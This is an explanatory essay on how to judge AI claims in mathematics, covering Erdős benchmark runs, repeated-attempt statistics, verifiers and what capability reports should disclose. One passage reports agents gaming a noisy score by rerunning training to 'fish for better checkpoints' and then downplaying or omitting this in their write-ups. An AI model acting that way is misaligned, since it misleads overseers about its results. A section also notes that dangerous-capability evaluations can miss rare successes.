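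George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent, which searches for proofs in Lean, on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public collection. It settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, traced the nine statements to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously solved four. For a fifth, the answer depended on the definition of density. The last two are still open, because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

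Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that collects Erdős's problems. He points out that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A system that works through the whole list will solve such problems first. Bloom lists a few exceptions, including problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers.

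Some problems listed as open have already been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers that he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but the model was recalling known solutions rather than producing new ones.

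The First Proof project instead collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research without publishing the solutions, so each had a known answer that wasn't online. In its second round, four AI systems tried the ten problems, and referees passed at least one solution to seven of them. Much of the gap between 70% and 1–2% probably comes from how people chose the problems.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

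Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, wanted to measure a success rate on hard problems, so they fixed their list before testing any model on it. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked 65 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, which became 68 conjectures. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The list reflects his own tastes, and the problems aren't completely independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, so one new idea could conceivably solve all seven.

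Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. Because Lean can check general proofs, the list could go beyond the kind of problem AlphaEvolve works on, where the answer is an object that a program can quickly score. The agent could run code, keep notes, delegate work to subagents and consult an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access. In an earlier benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, Adamczewski had found that neither the papers nor the tools for notes and delegation improved accuracy.

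GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 also solved none.

Astra had a larger budget than the other models because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rates. Attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. The correction is imperfect because Astra paced its work by a display that overstated its remaining budget.

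A model that failed may still have had a correct argument, since it also had to write the argument in Lean. That can take a lot of work. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in problem 90 in May in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes most of that length to a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite but that had to be proved from scratch in Lean.

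### The same problems again

Two solutions in 68 attempts could come from a model with a small chance of solving each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom later made many more attempts with Astra, less systematically, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's set-up, and Astra solved three more problems. The last two columns of the table give 95% limits on Astra's chance of success per attempt.

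| Problem | Solved | Cost of the solutions | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 61% | 100% |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 47% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 10% | 90% |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 2% | 86% |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 2% | 86% |
| Any problem that Astra failed three times | 0 of 3 | – | 0% | 63% |

If each attempt has a 61% chance of success, six attempts in a row succeed about 5% of the time (0.61^6). A lower chance would make six successes even less likely, so 61% is the lower limit. Similarly, a model with a 63% chance of success fails three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37^3). These calculations assume the chance is the same for every attempt, which is only roughly true here because the budgets and set-ups varied.

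The lower limit for problem 74 is also a little too high. The problem attracts attention because Astra solved it in the benchmark run, so that run shouldn't really count as a test of whether Astra can solve it again. Without that run, Astra has five successes in five attempts, and the lower limit is 55%.

Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, for a total of 172 failed attempts. Astra's chance of solving any one problem is still very uncertain after three failures, but its average chance across the group can be estimated more precisely from all 172. If Astra had a 5% chance of success per attempt on every one of those problems, the probability of it failing all 172 would be about 1 in 7,000. Its average chance per attempt on them is probably below 1.7%.

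Astra's chance of success therefore varied widely. It was more than half on problem 74 and averaged under 2% on the unsolved group. Problems 74 and 126 were within the model's reach, and the search across the list had found them. One success in three on problems 548 and 571 could be luck, or Astra may be able to solve them fairly often.

Finding out which problems were within reach cost far more than solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom spent more than $220,000 on all their attempts, and the 14 successful ones cost $4,566 altogether, about 2% of the total.

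The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Twelve of the conjectures that Astra had failed to solve were solved within about two months, although the model behind that release was stronger than Astra and didn't have to work within Epoch AI's limits.

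### What repeated success rules out

Blind guessing can't explain even one of Astra's proofs, because a long random string has practically no chance of passing Lean's checks. Restricting the guesses to sensible steps doesn't improve the odds nearly enough. If a proof had only 50 steps, with ten plausible options at each, a program that tried a trillion combinations a second for 72 hours would have about one chance in 4 × 10^32 of finding it. Such a search could succeed only if valid proofs were extraordinarily common.

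Repeated success also makes a less extreme kind of luck an unlikely explanation, in which a model reasons sensibly but rarely finds the idea it needs. If it found the idea once in a hundred attempts, the chance of six successes in six attempts would be one in a trillion.

The successful attempts didn't all use the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought there were three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. They consider these counts provisional because mathematicians can disagree about whether two proofs are really the same.

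Problem 126 concerns the primes that divide the sums of pairs drawn from *n* different whole numbers. For example, the pairs from 1, 3 and 5 have sums 4, 6 and 8, which are divisible only by the primes 2 and 3. In their first joint paper, Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of primes must grow at least as fast as log *n*. Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra's three arguments show that it grows at least as fast as *n*^(1/8), *n*^(1/3) and *n*^(1/2), respectively. Ignoring constant factors, the last bound gives 1,000 primes for a million numbers, compared with about 14 for log *n*.

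Astra produced three arguments with three different exponents. If it had memorised a forgotten proof or stumbled on a single trick, it would probably have produced the same proof each time. The differences make those explanations less likely and suggest that Astra could approach the problem from several directions.

Astra had no published solutions to copy, but its ideas may not be new, because a model can solve an open problem by combining known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously hard problem may need only a small change to an existing method. All three arguments for problem 126 are elementary and fairly short. If a model solves a problem every time, human mathematicians may have overlooked an accessible solution. Bloom considers the solution to problem 571 the hardest of the five, and he expects it will take some time to work out how the proof relates to earlier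 research.

A short proof can still be hard to find. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962. It concerns how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree (a connected network without loops) of a given size. Bloom calls Astra's proof surprisingly short and elegant, but Astra found it in only one of three attempts.

These results also don't show how much trial and error went on within an attempt. In problem 1, which goes back to 1931, the task is to choose *n* whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same total, while keeping the largest number small. Powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*, and Astra proved that it can. Its two disproofs used essentially the same argument,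 but one cost $405 and the other $1,384. Something other than the final idea must account for the difference, such as abandoned approaches or trouble with Lean. Someone could check this in the solution transcripts that Epoch AI has published and linked from its results page, which include the model's reasoning and the code it ran.

### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. It sorted them into 372 groups of results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9%, but not every result is a complete solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another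 27% as solved in special cases, which puts the rate of full solutions at about 6%.

OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős problems cost a similar amount, $326 on average. In August, OpenAI announced ten results by an early version of Astra and valued the tokens needed to find them at about $2,000 in total, or about $200 each (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

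The three-hour average covers only the attempts that produced results. If the model had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it would have used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result. The true figure may be higher, because failures often take longer than successes. In Epoch AI's benchmark, failed attempts usually ran until they reached the spending limit.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. That rules out much human steering, but OpenAI could still have sent the same prompt many times and kept the best answer. If the three hours include every attempt at a solved problem, there was little time for repeated attempts.

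Some of the results also build on others. One settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, and that four of the papers cite another, about the Riemann zeta function. The 372 successes therefore weren't all separate, and at some stage information passed from one problem to another.

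That zeta function result is the best known in the release and the least typical. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's important zeros lie on one line, and the paper excluded them from a strip on either side of it, a quarter of the region where they could have been. OpenAI said that the result didn't come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours, so the average is a poor guide to how long the most important results took. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which illustrates how a major advance can come from recombining known ideas.

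Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, the kind of result that Andrew Blumberg said he would expect from AI. A system can sometimes find a counterexample by generating and testing candidates, but testing individual cases cannot prove a statement about infinitely many. The release is therefore hard to explain as a large search for counterexamples.

The label is only a rough guide to the search, though. Epoch AI describes Astra's disproof of problem 74 as a counterexample, but Astra found a rule limiting how far a network may depart from a simple structure, and a proof about every network that obeys it. A search for a general proof can also involve plenty of trial and error, as one argument after another is tried. Readers would need to see the discarded arguments to tell how much trial and error there was. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for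 only ten results, under 3% of the total, and a summary can leave out the ideas that failed.

### The unit distance and Jacobian counterexamples

Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that AI companies had disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. Two of these results, from the spring and summer, disproved famous conjectures with very different kinds of counterexample.

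Problem 90, the unit distance problem, is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. The conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points could disprove it. The model needed a method for building ever larger arrangements and a proof that the number of unit distances in them grows faster than Erdős conjectured. A program that drew arrangements and counted distances might have suggested a pattern but couldn't have supplied the proof.

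It is unclear how often the model would find the proof again. MindStudio, a software vendor, discusses a figure of 48% for single attempts at the problem but doubts that it refers to the full question. Even if it does, models tested after May could have seen the published proof.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to another. It says that if such a map stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. On July 19, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, which he said he had discovered using Claude Fable 5. Checking a counterexample takes only ordinary algebra, to calculate the factor and show that the map sends two different points to the same place.

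Candidates are easy to check, so a program could test many of them, but a blind search would have been hopeless. A map of degree three in three dimensions has 60 coefficients. If each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3^60 (about 4 × 10^28) possible maps, and a program that checked a trillion a second would need over a billion years to test them all. Higher degrees make the number much larger. This supports Terence Tao's judgment that brute force was highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

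The result may have come from a mixture of insight and search. Someone who knew what form the map should take might have only a few coefficients left to find, and a computer could test the possible values in seconds. Alpöge's announcement established the answer and the model he used. Readers could learn more about the search from the number of forms he and Claude tried first than from the final polynomials.

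### Agent teams and the Riemann hypothesis

The October results make the summer's large teams look less essential. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, 6,500 to 130,000 times as many as Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result. The team of 64 subagents that proved the cycle double cover conjecture falls between the two in size. But the problems differ, so the comparison doesn't show that a single agent could have solved Navier–Stokes.

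The Navier–Stokes work also involved a search across problems, since OpenAI used more than half of that week's tokens on other questions. OpenAI's totals don't show how many constructions the agents tried on Navier–Stokes itself.

A search across problems is a less convincing explanation for the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that one could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier results were just famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people most often named in advance. This argument is strong but incomplete, because people had also named other problems, and some of those remain unsolved.

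Alpöge directed much of the work. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's point that most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, whereas Alpöge applied his expertise in repeated work with Claude over months. Mowshowitz quotes at length from the note Alpöge released with the proof, where Alpöge recalls setting the direction himself. He had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he led Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline covers less than six weeks, from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the proof of a more general hypothesis on November 16.

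He describes one of Claude's steps. In the 20th century, Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for certain algebraic systems. His argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of *X* terms, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* links. Alpöge found this length astonishing at first, but on reflection he thought it was the only one possible.

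If that account is accurate, Claude selected one length for a reason connected to the problem, as the test for selectivity requires. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments, but he works for Anthropic and was recalling the ones that impressed him most. The passages Mowshowitz quotes don't give the number of failed approaches or the total computation, so they show that the search included reasoning but not how much else it included.

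The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis gives little help in telling persistent reasoning from brute-force trial and error, because the finished code contains only the steps that worked. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day, after dozens of people had compiled the code. According to Torres, Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians expect to spend years extracting the ideas from it.

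## Why the distinction matters when judging capability claims

A proof that passes Lean's checks is valid even if the system found it on its millionth guess. How the system found it matters when people use the proof to predict something else, such as whether the system can do work that no program can check.

### The argument from transfer

The argument that the distinction matters has three premises: brute force takes more computation as the search space grows; it needs a fast, reliable verifier because almost everything it produces is wrong; and many important tasks have no such verifier. If all three hold, a brute-force success gives little reason to expect success on a larger problem, or on one whose answers are hard to check.

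Falling prices offset some of the growth in cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI report that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

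After a 13-fold fall in price, the same budget covers a search space 13 times as large, which is equivalent to adding fewer than four yes-or-no choices. At that rate, it would take more than ten years before trying every order of twenty letters cost as little as trying every order of ten does now. Unguided search probably gains even less, because a program that tests every combination in order benefits mainly from cheaper computing. The price of a given score fell about six times faster than the price of computing, so most of the fall must have other causes, such as models that need less computation for the same score.

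The 13-fold figure is also an average. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold for the 2024 AIME. If the cost of an effort like the Navier–Stokes proof, estimated at $6.5 million, fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $38,000 in two years. At 3.23-fold a year, it would be about $620,000.

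A reader named Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, wrote that completed work also requires retries, a verifier and a person to approve the result. She expects the price of these to fall much more slowly.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

A verifier's mistakes matter more when the search is poorly guided. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in a thousand. If a well-guided solver's candidates are right one time in ten, about 99% of those that pass are right. If a blind solver's candidates are right one time in a million, the verifier is almost useless, because about a thousand wrong answers pass for every right one.

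In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe agents that exploited a noisy score. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. Human researchers had recently published one, but neither agent had seen it. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

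Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. After Owen and Bye excluded the effect of the reruns and allowed for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The noisy score doesn't fully explain the failure, because newer models that had probably seen the human method in training couldn't match it either. Carrying out a known idea was also difficult.

### Tasks without a verifier

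A city can't try a thousand transport plans and keep the one that works best after twenty years. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even in mathematics, most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can quickly test.

Lean weakens this premise, because it can check such proofs. As people build verifiers for more kinds of work, search becomes useful for more of it. But Lean can't check whether a statement was worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the right lemma harder than proving it. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) adds that other mathematicians have to understand a result and use it in their own work, which its authors and their tools can't achieve alone. Choosing what to measure can be hard for a model too. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, five models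 fell below the target in a November 2026 test of machine learning research where they had to devise their own evaluation metrics.

The transfer argument explains why a brute-force success might not carry over to other tasks, but it doesn't show that a success based on reasoning will. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, yet in July 2026 it scored only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

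Part of the problem was the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with a special set-up. A poor result on a new kind of task can therefore come from the test conditions, and may soon be surpassed.

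### Sutton on search and learning

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, building human knowledge into programs helped at first and then held them back, while search and learning kept improving as computation became cheaper. He thinks many chess researchers missed this lesson when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Having tried to build human chess knowledge into their programs, they complained that brute-force search "was not a general strategy" and wasn't how people played. Sutton's other examples are Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

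Sutton's argument is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a result because the machine didn't think like a person. It is less effective against the transfer argument. Sutton recommends learning as well as search, and the successful Go programs learned from self-play which positions were promising, so they had guidance even though no person supplied it. His examples also all have a way to score an answer. Games have winners, and a program can compare a transcript or an image label with one that a person wrote.

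A model can also learn from one search how to guide the next. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model that solved a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts may solve similar problems once in ten. AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system with the tools to do this. The system's agents write and test programs for grid puzzles, or try out theories about the rules of a game, and a recorder saves their work in a form developers can use for further training. One competition entry for each of the two benchmarks used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the high scores to many design choices together, so we can't tell from the scores how much the training contributed.

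A problem that takes a long search today may therefore need only one or two guesses next year. Forecasters should allow for this, but they shouldn't credit the current model with a skill it doesn't yet have. The training needs a verifier to pick out the successes, and what the model learns may not extend to tasks without one.

### Chollet on skill and intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, is more sceptical about what high performance shows. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for much else. Developers can instead give a machine skill through built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good response.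 In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and uses that response. With enough data it could play very well, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything different.

In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to Chollet's measure:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system needed in training. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but the first has priors and experience adding up to 0.3 and the second has 0.9, the first scores three times as high.

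Chollet's formula doesn't include computation, which he mentions only as a possible addition. A solver that tests a billion programs against the same three examples has still received only three examples' worth of experience. By this measure, it could do as well as a solver that worked out the right program by reasoning. Trying moves in an unfamiliar game does add experience, because the game's responses provide new information.

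ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks, does consider computation. Its *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task and describes the relationship as "a key measure of efficiency". The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need when they first play the game. Trying moves blindly lowers this score, but computation between moves doesn't. Schema, the software that Zeng and colleagues built, has a model write the rules of the game as a program, test that program against the record of earlier moves, and then plan inside it. Only the moves it makes in the actual game count towards the score, however many plans it considers in the program.

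*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it. Sutton's and Chollet's views also overlap. Sutton wants systems that can make discoveries themselves instead of storing people's, and Chollet gives no credit to a program that merely contains its programmer's solution. Sutton's history helps predict which methods will eventually reach a high score, while Chollet's argument is more useful for deciding what that score implies about a different task.

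### Four claims from one success

Tao states the general claim about AI and mathematics as follows. Some AI tools can, at some expense and with some human supervision, carry out some research tasks with some rate of success. Each "some" leaves a detail unspecified. Two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about what AI can do because they fill in these details differently, so a single success may lead people to make different claims.

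| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Does it matter how the system searched? |
|---|---|---|
| The system solved this problem | A solution that passes a reliable check | No |
| It can do this reliably | Repeated attempts at this and similar problems, including the failures | No, for problems like those tested |
| It can do this at a certain price | Total spending, including on failures | Only when predicting the price of different problems |
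| It can do similar work without a verifier | Tests with the verifier switched off | Yes, especially when no such test is possible |

Brute force can be reliable. A program that tests all hundred numbers in the remainder puzzle succeeds every time, while a solver that reasons about remainders may make a mistake. A rare success is weak evidence of reliability, whichever method produced it.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000 because most attempts fail, although the two solutions in their main test cost under $250 each. Predicting the cost of solving a larger problem also requires knowing how the system searched. Suppose a search costs $100 and the next problem adds ten yes-or-no choices. A blind search would then cost about $100,000, but a solver that could settle nine of those choices by a short argument would cost little more than $200.

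The best way to find out whether a system can work without a verifier is to switch the verifier off and check the answers afterwards. Testers who can do this don't need to decide whether the system reasoned persistently or used brute-force trial and error. The distinction matters most when nobody can check the answers even afterwards, or when checking would take years. In those cases, some of the best evidence is how the system solved other problems.

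### Dangerous capabilities

Success through brute force counts in an assessment of dangerous capabilities if a misuser could pay for the attempts and check the results. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt costs $5. An attacker who can test the results on a private copy of the software would pay about $5,000 on average. If the price per attempt fell 13-fold in a year, the average would drop to about $385. The attack would do the same damage whether the model understood the software or tried things until one worked.

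An evaluator can easily miss a capability when the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, because ten attempts would all fail 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in a thousand, the evaluator would need about 3,000 failures without a success, which would cost $15,000. Tillman thinks that dangerous-capability evaluations become much harder when models keep improving beyond the computation used in training. A model that fails within the evaluator's budget may succeed for someone who wants to misuse it and has more to spend.

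Brute force is less of a threat when checking each attempt is slow, expensive or visible to others. An attacker who has to test every attempt on a live system may get caught after the first few failures, and one who needs weeks of laboratory work per test can't run a thousand tests. For these risks, evaluators should focus on how good the model's first few attempts are.

### What a report should disclose

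Tao observes that most public evidence about AI and mathematics didn't come from controlled conditions. Companies announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't report how many attempts they made, how much computation and human help they used, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems, which makes it hard to tell when models first became capable of a result or which models are best.

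A report that dealt with these complaints would give:

- the problems the system tried, who chose them, and whether they did so before seeing any results
- the number of attempts at each problem
- the budget, in money and computation, with the failures included
- whether the system could use the verifier during an attempt, and how often
- how people selected the answers or scores they reported
- what happened in the failed attempts
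- what help people gave, and how much of the solution was already known
- how other models did on the same problems under the same conditions.

In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, the agents had the Lean verifier in their workspace and could check drafts as they went. Their successes therefore don't show how well they would write proofs without it.

Choosing which runs to count can raise a score, even when the choice is disclosed. Zeng and colleagues report about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude models. They ran every game with Claude Opus 4.8, then used Claude Fable 5 to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each. If each model had an even chance of scoring 0 or 100 on a game, a single run would average 50, but this rule would average 75. Zeng and colleagues disclosed the rule, so readers can allow for it.

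Failed attempts are the most useful evidence for telling reasoning from trial and error. Tao encourages mathematicians to describe their false starts, and notes that current AI tools reveal little about how they solve problems, especially when companies keep the models' workings secret. He also recommends the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It calls for mathematicians to include a section in their papers on the tools and computational resources they used.

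### An invented claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model has designed 12 antennas to specifications that engineers had been unable to meet, at $40 per design. Every design worked in a simulator.

The company then publishes the details. The model made 50 attempts at each of 400 specifications. At $40 per attempt, that comes to $800,000, or about $67,000 for each of the 12 designs. Two of the designs match old patents, and another exploits an error in the simulator and wouldn't work if built. The remaining nine cost about $89,000 each.

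The model met four of the nine specifications in half of its attempts. In those attempts, it typically simulated six designs, and each failure led to a change that made sense given the physics. It met each of the other five specifications only once in 50 attempts, after simulating thousands of random variations.

Finally, the company repeats all nine sets of 50 attempts with the simulator switched off, and engineers check the designs afterwards. On the four specifications that the model had often met, it succeeds in 80 of 200 attempts, down from 100. On the other five specifications, it succeeds in none of 250 attempts, down from 5.

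The drop from five successes to none is weaker evidence than it looks. The company retested these five specifications because the model had met each of them once, so the true success rates could be well below 2%. If they were all 0.5%, the model would have a 29% chance of failing all 250 attempts, even with the simulator on. The logs are better evidence that the model relied on the simulator, since they show it trying thousands of variations to find one that passed.

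| Claim | What the details support |
|---|---|
| The model solved these problems | Nine of the 12 |
| It can do so reliably | Four of the 400, at about 50% per attempt |
| It costs $40 per design | About $80 for those four, but about $89,000 for each new design on a similar list |
| It can work without a simulator | On those four, in about 40% of attempts |

A manufacturer that needs one of the nine antennas can use the design and ignore the rest of the table. A manufacturer with a new specification should expect about a 2% chance of getting a design for $2,000, unless it can tell in advance that its specification resembles the four that the model met often. Neither can tell from these figures whether the new model improves on the company's previous one. If the previous model met eight of the same nine specifications with the same budget and simulator, it already had most of the announced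 ability.
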